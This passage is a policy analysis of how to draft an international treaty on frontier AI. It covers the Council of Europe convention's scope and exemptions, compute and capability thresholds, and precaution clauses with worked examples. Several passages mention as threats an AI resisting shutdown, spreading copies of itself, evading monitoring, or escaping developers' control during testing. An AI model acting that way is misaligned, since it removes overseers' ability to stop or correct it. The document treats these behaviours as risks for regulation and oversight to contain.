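Article 2 of the convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, such as a forecast, text, an image, advice or a decision. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and its outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The word "infers" excludes ordinary software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a payroll program that applies a tax table. The definition covers both a spam filter that has learned from examples and a frontier model.

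The negotiators took this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised its version in November 2023. According to the explanatory report published with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), they did so because shared terms make it easier to align national laws. Parties may make the definition more precise in their national law, but they may not narrow it. The definition fits the AI agents of 2026 as easily as the chatbots of 2023. But it does not distinguish a small system from a very powerful one, so a treaty with stricter duties for frontier AI would need a second definition.

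Article 3 limits the convention to activities in the lifecycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report counts everything from design to retirement as part of that lifecycle, including data collection, fine-tuning, testing and monitoring. A system that ranks job applicants is clearly covered, but one that schedules factory maintenance probably is not. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is arguably covered because it threatens the right to life, but Articles 1 to 3 do not mention dangers of that kind.

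### Public authorities and private companies

Each party must apply the whole convention to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. In the explanatory report, "public authority" covers bodies from town councils to supranational organisations, as well as private persons who exercise official powers. The full set of duties therefore covers a firm that assesses benefit claims under contract to a city.

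For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires only that a party "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, a party has to do more than acknowledge the risks, but it need not pass a law, and voluntary measures may be enough. A government that sponsored an industry code could therefore argue, with some justification, that it had complied.

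The rules for a model therefore depend on who uses it. The full convention applies if a city uses the model to screen housing applications, but if a bank uses it to screen loan applications, the rules depend on what the bank's government has declared. The company that developed the model for general sale is in the same position as the bank, so the looser duty covers most of what frontier developers do.

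### How negotiators arrived at the private-sector clause

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) used interviews to reconstruct the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. The Commission did not want the treaty to conflict with the EU's AI Act, which was still in draft, so it slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began in the spring of 2023.

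The Commission wanted an "opt-out" model, in which the treaty would cover companies by default and a state that wanted to exempt them would have to do so openly. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors, so it insisted on an "opt-in" model, in which the duties would reach companies only if a state chose to extend them. President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, Congress had passed no general AI law, and American officials did not want a treaty to go beyond domestic policy. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

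Civil society groups, including AlgorithmWatch and Access Now, wanted equal duties for the public and private sectors. They argued that most of the risk comes from how companies design and use AI. Companies said little. They saw early on that the treaty would place no new duties on them directly, and fewer of their representatives attended the plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft.

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in side won, conceding only the compulsory declaration to the Commission. Global Partners Digital describes the outcome as a compromise that covers the private sector but lets each state choose its method. Global Partners Digital's reading fits the text better, since every party has a binding duty to address private risks. In practice the difference may be small, because Article 3 sets no minimum for "appropriate measures". CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*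 reports that the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

The dispute reflected a choice between precise, demanding duties and a text that many states could sign. The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, chose wider participation. They gave up little at home, where the AI Act would bind companies anyway. Civil society groups warned that the treaty would become a declaration of principles, and won some stronger provisions elsewhere, notably the duty in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI systems.

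The treaty's breadth attracted signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, but none of them has ratified it so far. President Trump later rescinded the executive order that had shaped the American position, but the clause that negotiators wrote to suit that position remains, and any future party can use it. Negotiators who expect a similar demand could offer a time-limited concession, such as a right to rely on voluntary measures for the first three years after a state joins.

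### What the EU and Ukraine declared

The Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces two declarations under Article 3(1)(b), which show how much parties' approaches can differ. In its declaration of 15 May 2026, the EU says it "will apply the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It will do so by implementing the AI Act, and it notes that other EU laws may contribute. Companies therefore don't face a second set of rules. But the EU has also committed to the convention's standards, so if it weakened the AI Act below them, it would have to meet them another way or amend its declaration.

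When it signed in May 2025, Ukraine declared that it "shall take other appropriate measures" with respect to private entities. The declaration does not specify a law, an authority or a date. Once Ukraine ratifies, it will have to address the risks in a way consistent with the convention's purpose, but another government would struggle to show that it had not done so. Several other signatories, including Albania, Armenia and Switzerland, made no declaration when they signed and can still make one on ratification.

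A future treaty could still let each party choose its method but require its declaration to list the laws or codes it relies on and the public body responsible for them. This would at least give governments something specific to compare. The treaty could also allow later amendments to a declaration only if they strengthen the protection.

### National security, defence and research

Article 3 contains three exemptions of differing strength. The defence exemption is absolute, since matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. The drafters copied these words from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI.

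A party need not apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. The exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, not the type of organisation, so a company working for an intelligence service can benefit. It does not cover ordinary police work or the civilian uses of a system that also serves national security. These limits are useful only if someone enforces them, and Article 3 does not set up any procedure for checking a government's claim that security is at stake.

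The main negotiators swapped positions on national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly because that would make it hard for governments that abuse human rights to join. EU governments insisted that security was a national matter and had it removed from the AI Act too, so the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it and could not agree. The United States gave way. Civil society groups feared that the exemption would become a blanket excuse for abuses, and they secured the reference to human rights law.

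A treaty on frontier AI could not copy this exemption unchanged. Governments regard the most capable models as strategic assets, and a developer with a defence contract could claim that most of its work relates to national security. A narrower clause would exempt particular uses, such as intelligence analysis, but keep the training and safety testing of the underlying model within scope. A government could still withhold sensitive details from other parties but would have to apply the safety duties.

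The convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had asked for duties from the design stage onward, at least for high-risk systems, but officials feared that these would stifle innovation and thought that harm arises mainly in use. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development must in principle comply as well. The provisions on safe innovation and on exchanging information about risks apply even to exempt research.

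The officials' reasoning is sound for a system that sorts job applications, which harms nobody until an employer uses it. The reasoning fails for frontier models, which can cause harm before release if thieves copy them or if they escape their developers' control during testing. Developers also use new models internally for months, and Article 3 leaves it unclear whether a system that only its maker uses has been "made available". In the Paris Call of November 2026, the commitment on shutting models down avoids this gap because it also covers training and internal use. A treaty could likewise apply its safety duties from the start of any training that exceeds a stated level of risk.

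### Drawing the line by training compute

Most proposals have defined that level by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins. Regulators can also trace it, because training needs large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using such thresholds only to select models for closer scrutiny, then choosing safeguards based on evaluations and risk assessments.

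Scholefield and colleagues collected the thresholds that researchers and lawmakers had proposed by early 2025. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil chose the lowest threshold in their draft treaty to prohibit dangerous AI. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty has two limits.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (operations) | Consequence or status |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Parties would review the figure at least once a year |
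| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory could go higher, up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Part of their plan to certify states |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Also considers model size and expected capabilities |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models "with systemic risk" |
| Biden executive order | 10²⁶ | Reporting by developers; since rescinded |
| California bill SB 1047 | 10²⁶ | Vetoed in 2024 |

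The upper end of these figures is already out of date, because a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed much of the frontier in 2026. On 4 December 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A LessWrong forum user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training. The largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶, since the disclosure covers only most of the models.

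Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also thinks that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs used alone would miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Laboratories usually keep their compute figures secret, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. A treaty that uses a compute threshold therefore has to require developers to report their figures to a regulator, including for models they believe fall just below the threshold.

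### How fast a threshold ages

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about a threefold reduction each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of about six each year. The paper places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests, and assumes that capability C depends on training compute F as C = k log F + b. Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families, each with its own fixed training method, gave an average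 k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual reduction factor is exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

If the yearly gain is g, a threshold T must fall to T/gⁿ after n years to catch the same capability. With a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold of 10²⁶ must fall by a factor of 36 over two years, to about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The result depends heavily on g, and Ho and colleagues consider anything from 1 (no gain) to 50 possible.

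| Yearly efficiency gain | Cut needed after two years | New level for a 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 36-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50-fold | 2,500-fold | 4 × 10²² |

The tenfold reduction that Anthropic recommends would offset about fifteen months of progress at the sixfold rate. Because the rate is so uncertain, a treaty should not prescribe an automatic yearly cut. It would be safer to require a technical body to test, at least once a year, what models just below the threshold can do.

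Lower thresholds also make a treaty harder to verify. Chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so on its figures the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold each year. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters of chips, in more places and with more owners. This eventually becomes impractical, and the treaty would then have to rely more on controlling access to finished models and on defences against their misuse.

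The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold catches more models over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold.

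The treaty's purpose determines whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. If the parties want to control a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons, the threshold should fall as developers need fewer resources to build that capability, but if they want to monitor only the few most advanced developers, it should rise as the most advanced systems improve. A treaty with both aims needs separate thresholds with separate duties.

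Drafters must also define what counts as training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU wrote its rule. Developers now gain much of their models' capability from later training, from data that other models generate, and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. If the definition leaves these out, a developer can build a highly capable model and stay below the threshold. Extra computation while a model answers questions also improves its results, but training thresholds don't count it.

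### Capability, risk and an amendable list

A treaty could instead define its scope by what models can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed shared limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model and its ability to evade monitoring with measures of how much AI contributes to building new AI.

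With an index of general capability, like the one Ho and colleagues built, the parties would not have to infer capability from compute. But the index averages over many skills, and a model with a modest overall score might be dangerously good at one of them. Tests of specific dangerous skills are closer to what governments worry about, but they are still unreliable, since small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is far from building a weapon. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, capability alone cannot determine which training runs need permission.

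Scope by risk is wider still. The Council of Europe's convention uses it, and so does the CIGI proposal, with its four levels of global risk. Risk takes account of how people use a system, which compute and capability do not, and the wording does not go out of date. Its weakness is that someone has to judge the risk. The convention leaves that to each party, so two governments can classify the same system differently and both claim to comply. That may be tolerable for a human rights treaty, where national courts already apply similar standards. But in a treaty meant to restrain competitors, each government would have a reason to find its own developers' models acceptable.

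For frontier AI, it is probably best to combine compute and capability criteria and put the details in an annex that the parties can amend. A drafter could write: "This Convention applies to any AI model, whether or not available to users, that exceeds the training computation listed in Annex I, or that has, or can reasonably be expected to acquire, a capability listed there." The compute threshold would identify large models before training, and the capability list would cover efficient models that fall below that threshold. The words "whether or not available to users" would bring in models used only internally.

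The procedure for changing the annex matters as much as its first contents. One tested model is the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species (CITES), whose parties can add a species to either of its two main lists by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after ninety days for every party that has not entered a reservation. Reservations make such a system easier to accept, but in an AI treaty, one reservation by a state with several frontier developers could exempt most of the models the change was meant to cover. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol avoid this problem because they bind all parties. Governments that host developers are unlikely to accept that rule for every entry in the annex, but they might accept it for revisions of the compute figure within limits set in the treaty. They would keep the right to object when the parties add a new capability.

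## Writing the principles, above all precaution

Once negotiators have settled which systems and actors a treaty covers, they write the principles that will guide how parties govern them. A party either meets or breaks a rule, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, whereas a principle such as transparency is a reason to favour one outcome, and a government may have to weigh it against another principle, such as privacy. Precaution needs the most careful drafting, because governments will have to regulate frontier AI while experts still disagree about how dangerous it is.

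### What a principles article does in law

Courts and diplomats use principles mainly to interpret other clauses. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, they read each provision in its context and take account of other international rules that bind the parties. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, treated principles such as sustainable development as relevant "in giving substance to the duty to co-operate". Similarly, a duty to take "appropriate measures" against loss of control of AI would require more of a government if the same treaty contained a principle of precaution.

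A few words in a principles article can also influence what a later protocol contains and who stays out of it. Under the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", industrialised countries were to take the lead. When the parties agreed in 1995 to negotiate what became the Kyoto Protocol, they used that principle to rule out new commitments for developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against joining any agreement with that exemption, and the United States stayed out of the protocol.

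A state can seldom win a case on a principle alone, because principles rarely specify what a government must do. Some drafters choose vague wording deliberately. Under Article 3 of the climate convention, for example, the parties "shall be guided" by its principles, wording that the United States pressed for so that the principles would not become obligations.

### The Council of Europe's list

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's AI convention opens more firmly, saying that each party "shall implement" the principles, though in a manner suited to its own legal system. According to the convention's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters deliberately kept the principles general so that governments could apply them flexibly as the technology changed. Hoxtell notes that the European Court of Human Rights could consult the report when interpreting the convention, so the report's examples may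 carry some weight.

| Principle | Duty on each party | Examples in the explanatory report |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7) | Measures "to respect" them | People keep control over how AI affects their lives |
| Transparency and oversight (Article 8) | Measures "to ensure" adequate requirements, fitted to context and risk | Labels on AI-generated content, audits, protection for whistleblowers |
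| Accountability and responsibility (Article 9) | Measures "to ensure" them when AI harms human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Liability rules and clear lines of responsibility |
| Equality and non-discrimination (Article 10) | Measures "with a view to ensuring" respect for equality | Checks for bias in data, design and use |
| Privacy and data protection (Article 11) | Measures "to ensure" protection and effective safeguards | Existing data protection law |
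| Reliability (Article 12) | "As appropriate, measures to promote" it | Technical standards, safety and security by design |
| Safe innovation (Article 13) | "Called upon to enable, as appropriate," supervised testing environments | Regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out systems under supervision |

The wording weakens towards the end of the list, and Article 13 barely imposes a duty. Reliability, which includes safety and security, is the principle closest to current worries about frontier models, but a party need only "promote" it "as appropriate".

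### Principles proposed for a global treaty

Proposals for a wider treaty usually add human control, fair sharing of benefits, and responsibilities that differ with capacity. They also include transparency, often with more attention to what developers must tell governments.

A December 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's text proposed a preamble that named "human agency and oversight" and "technical robustness and safety", but the final preamble contains neither phrase. The OECD's AI principles have more practical wording, under which people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, warn that an advanced system might resist shutdown or spread copies of itself across the internet. A principle of human control should therefore cover testing as well as design. A drafter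 could write: "Each Party shall ensure that the developer of any model within the scope of this Convention maintains, and regularly tests, the means to stop the model and to withdraw every copy under the developer's control."

A transparency principle should specify who receives the information. The public, a national regulator and other governments need different information, and if the clause mentions none of them, a party can claim to satisfy it with whatever its developers already publish.

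Whether some countries join may depend on a promise to share benefits fairly. The World Internet Conference devotes a chapter of its proposed framework to inclusiveness, including equality among countries in developing and applying AI. Countries could easily agree on the phrase "equitable access to the benefits of AI", but it does not specify whether they would receive finished models, computing power or money.

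Environmental law often varies states' responsibilities with their capacity, but this variation needs a limit. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained why in its advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). Mining companies need a state to sponsor them, and the chamber reasoned that if poorer states had lighter duties, companies would look for sponsors "of convenience" there. An AI developer could likewise place a data centre in a small country with few inspectors. Duties to provide money, training and expertise can vary with a state's means, but every state that hosts frontier training should have the same basic safety duties and should get help meeting them if it needs it.

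### The parts of a precaution clause

The precautionary principle deals with the excuse for inaction that science has not yet proved the danger. A clause on it has to settle what kind of threat triggers it, how much evidence is needed, what governments may or must then do, who has to prove what, and when governments review their measures. The best-known versions settle only some of these.

| | Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | Climate convention, Article 3(3) (1992) | World Charter for Nature, paragraph 11(b) (1982) |
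|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Serious or irreversible damage from climate change | Activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty; no minimum | Less than full scientific certainty; no minimum | Incomplete understanding of the effects is enough |
| Action | States "shall" not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Parties "should" take precautionary measures, at the lowest possible cost | The activity "should not proceed" |
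| Burden of proof | No rule | No rule | Proponents must show that benefits outweigh damage |
| Review | No rule | No rule in this article | No rule |
| Legal force | Non-binding declaration | Binding treaty, but with "should" | Non-binding UN resolution |

Principle 15 is weaker than it first appears because it only removes uncertainty as an excuse. A government can still postpone a measure because it costs too much or voters dislike it. Article 3(3) goes further by calling for parties to take precautionary measures, although the word "should" makes this closer to advice than to an order.

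The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted with only the United States voting against, contains the strong version of the precautionary principle. It reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring those who want to carry out a risky activity to justify it. Binding treaties have also reversed the burden, but for narrow categories of activity. Druzin and colleagues recount that, under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes had to report studies showing that this would not be hazardous. The 1996 London Protocol bans all dumping of waste at sea except for a short list of materials, which still need a permit.

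None of the three texts contains a rule on reviewing precautionary measures, but trade law does. Under Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, a government may restrict a product provisionally when scientific evidence is insufficient. It must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. That duty discourages governments from using temporary uncertainty to justify permanent protectionism. An AI treaty could include the same duty with a fixed deadline.

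### From a declaration to part of due diligence

Tribunals were slow to accept precaution as law. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body, ruling on Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel on genetically modified products observed that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law, which binds states without a treaty because they consistently follow it as an obligation. In 2010 the ICJ accepted, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that precaution could help interpret a treaty, but it refused to infer that the burden of proof had shifted to Uruguay.

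The 2011 seabed opinion changed the principle's standing in two ways. The regulations on seabed exploration required states to "apply a precautionary approach", as reflected in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, and the ITLOS chamber held that this turned Rio's non-binding statement into a binding obligation. It also found that precaution is "an integral part" of due diligence, even where the regulations do not apply. A state must therefore act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, and it breaches its duty if it disregards them. The chamber saw "a trend towards" making precaution customary law but did not find that it already was.

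Later opinions built on this. In 2024 the full tribunal advised that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases and need not wait for scientific certainty. According to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the ICJ adopted the 2011 wording on plausible indications in July 2025 and agreed that precaution is part of the duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, considers the court "unequivocal" that the principle applies where the science is uncertain. Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of states to safeguard the climate* (2025) notes that the court also listed precaution among the principles that guide how states interpret and apply other rules.

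Precaution therefore has a much firmer legal basis than it had in 2006, at least within environmental law. It now applies mostly through the due diligence standard. Verfassungsblog lists it as one of eight factors in that standard, along with others such as the available science, the urgency of the risk and a state's capabilities. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts give them great weight. The ICJ added that whether a risk of significant harm exists, and what diligence then requires, "should be determined objectively", so a government's claim that it sees no danger does not settle the question.

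The seabed case is the most useful precedent for an AI treaty. The words "shall apply a precautionary approach" in an operative article would create a duty whatever the status of precaution in general law. Governments wary of the precautionary principle prefer the word "approach", but the chamber treated the precautionary approach as fully binding. The French version of one standard mining contract uses "principle" where the English uses "approach".

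### The argument that states already have a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that even without a new treaty, precaution and the right to life already oblige governments to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. If they are right, a framework convention would spell out an existing obligation, and states that did not join would still be bound by that obligation.

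Druzin and colleagues conclude that the risk from advanced AI meets the test of "threats of serious or irreversible damage". They reason that experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control and destroy humanity, but many take the possibility seriously, and the damage would be irreversible. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers in language technology agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century. The survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, not how likely it was. Expert alarm probably amounts to a "plausible indication", but a tribunal would want the reasons behind it, such as test results that show models evading oversight.

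They next extend precaution beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety already use it to protect human health, and the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. This is one of the weakest steps in their argument. The opinions of 2011, 2024 and 2025 all concern environmental harm, and Arie Trouwborst, a scholar they cite as disagreeing with them, argues that in general international law the principle covers only such harm. The health treaties show that states can agree to apply precaution elsewhere, but not that it applies without their agreement.

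A further claim is that precaution requires action and does not merely permit it. The 2011 opinion supports this claim, as do European Union courts, which expect authorities to act once they learn of serious scientific information about a possible health risk. But the legal scholar James Crawford reads the principle more modestly, as justifying precautionary rules without requiring them. On that reading, a government can use the principle to defend AI restrictions against complaints from trading partners, but does not break the law if it does nothing.

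The other half of the argument rests on the right to life. Human rights treaties require states to protect people even from threats that private firms create. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody has yet died. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must assess the risks of AI and set up a system of licensing, security and supervision, though their paper leaves the details open.

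Some of these cases do not adequately support the argument. The Committee's endorsement of the precautionary approach concerns environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues also cite its decision on Daniel Billy and other Torres Strait Islanders, who complained that rising seas threatened their homes within ten to fifteen years. The Committee considered that future threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government accused of neglecting AI risk would surely argue that it, too, still had time to act.

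Enforcement is also difficult. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the Committee. People in other countries would also have to show that the state hosting a developer owes them duties. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has accepted this cross-border responsibility for environmental damage, but the European Court rejected it in April 2024, when young people in Portugal sued 32 other states over their greenhouse gas emissions.

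The argument is plausible and may succeed in some courts, especially against a government that has not tried to assess the risks posed by the developers it hosts, but it is too uncertain to replace a treaty clause. Even if a court accepted every step, a state could probably comply by passing a modest licensing law, because governments have wide discretion over how they protect life.

### Precaution in existing AI instruments

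The Council of Europe's convention, the only AI treaty so far, does not name the precautionary principle in its principles or its duties. Its nearest equivalent is Article 16, under which parties must adopt measures to identify, assess and prevent risks and, "where appropriate", require testing before first use. Each party must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention's explanatory report advises reserving bans for unacceptable risks and reviewing them, so that governments can lift them once better safeguards exist.

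Article 16 therefore covers action and review but not insufficient evidence. Measures must take account of the "severity and probability" of harm, but a government may have no sound way to estimate the probability that a new model will escape control, and the convention has no rule for that case. The convention also lets each party decide which uses are incompatible, whereas the ICJ would judge a comparable environmental risk objectively.

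UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics names the precautionary principle in its chapter on the environment. It favours precaution where evidence cannot show that an AI application will work as intended or that its safeguards justify using it. But the recommendation is soft law and was not written with frontier models in mind. A binding precaution clause for AI would be new. If some governments object to the name, drafters can put the same content in an article on risk management.

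### Objections and replies

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including regulation, which carries risks of its own. A ban on a powerful model might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a drug the model would have helped discover, so strict precaution would forbid both the ban and the model's release.

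Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for these cases, which calls for a large margin of safety achieved by the least costly means. This answers most of the objection, since a precaution clause can be limited to catastrophic harm. The rest is harder to answer for AI, because opponents of regulation also invoke catastrophe, warning that a hostile rival might build the decisive system first. The clause should therefore require governments to consider the dangers that a restriction would create, although it cannot establish which fear is better founded.

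Other critics think the principle is too vague to apply, and Druzin and colleagues concede that its exact meaning remains unclear. But due diligence is just as vague, and courts apply it regularly. Drafters can also make precaution more precise. Under the 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks, states set reference points for each stock, such as a minimum size, and agree in advance on what they will do if the stock falls below them, even though scientists may still dispute the count. An AI treaty could set agreed responses to test results in the same way.

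The objection to precaution with the most political support is that it slows beneficial uses. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain while its existential risks are disputed, so governments should wait to regulate those risks until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warn that exaggerated fears will lead to needless barriers and weaken economic growth.

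Waiting for knowledge makes sense if the knowledge will arrive in time. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, speaking for small island states during the 1991 climate negotiations, warned that it might come too late: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Some precautionary measures, such as a duty to test, also produce the missing knowledge. According to the explanatory report, regulation can also help innovators, who cannot safely build on insecure systems and may lose out to more reckless competitors.

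But McGinnis, Castro and McLaughlin have a strong case against a general reversal of the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues suggest that governments should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects. Nobody understands any current frontier model that well, so the rule would ban them all, along with many less capable systems that people use safely every day.

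### Three clauses and one uncertain test

An example shows how much the drafting matters. Suppose a developer has trained a model that exceeds the treaty's compute threshold. Independent evaluators recruit 80 people with no training in biology and give them a harmless planning task that resembles one stage of making a dangerous pathogen. Of the 40 people who can use the model, 14 succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 who have only a search engine.

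The success rates are 35 and 20 per cent, a difference of 15 percentage points. But the groups are so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −4 to +34 points. The model may give no help at all, or it may nearly triple a novice's chance of success. The evaluators would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

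The treaty could contain any of these clauses:

- **Weak:** "Where a model threatens serious or irreversible harm, Parties should not treat scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures."
- **Middle:** "Where there are plausible indications that a model could cause mass casualties or other serious and irreversible harm, the Party hosting its developer shall take proportionate provisional measures without waiting for scientific certainty. That Party shall require the developer to supply the evidence needed to assess the risk, shall consider any risks that the measures create, and shall review them within 90 days and whenever significant new evidence appears."
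- **Strong:** "No Party shall permit the release or internal use of a model within the scope of this Convention until its developer has demonstrated to an independent authority that the model does not materially increase the risk of mass casualties."

| Clause | What the host state must do after the test | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nothing specific; it may allow release without conditions | Almost nothing, since the state can cite cost or deny that a threat exists |
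| Middle | Restrict the model for now, obtain better evidence, and review within 90 days | Ignoring the result, failing to demand evidence, or missing the review date |
| Strong | Forbid release and internal use | Allowing either |

Under the weak clause, a cautious government could cite the result to defend a restriction, while a reluctant one could ignore the result at little legal risk.

Under the middle clause, the result is a plausible indication of danger, though not proof. The host state might allow release on condition that the developer blocks detailed answers on pathogens and keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, out of public reach. It would also order the larger trial. The state could relax the conditions at the review if that trial found a difference of only one or two points, but it would have good reason to keep or tighten them if the trial confirmed the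 15-point difference.

Under the strong clause, the developer fails because the data cannot exclude a large effect. The larger trial might not help. Even if exactly 20 per cent succeeded in both groups of 140, the interval would run from about −9 to +9 points. To bring it within 5 points either way, the evaluators would need about 490 people in each group, for just one of the many tasks that matter. The strong clause therefore works as a ban unless the treaty states how much remaining risk is acceptable.

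The middle clause suits the general provisions best, although governments will argue over "plausible" and "proportionate". An annex could reduce these disputes by listing approved tests and the results that require action. If only a statistically significant result counted, a developer could avoid restrictions by running trials too small to detect anything. An estimated difference of, say, 10 points in a trial of a required minimum size would be a safer trigger for action, although it would cause some false alarms that the review would later correct.

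The strong clause still suits a protocol on a few narrowly defined activities, much as the London Protocol reverses the burden of proof for dumping at sea. One candidate is training a model to copy itself to outside computers without permission. Few legitimate products depend on such training, and it is reasonable to ask developers to prove that it is safe before they attempt it.

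## Writing a duty to cooperate that a state can be shown to breach

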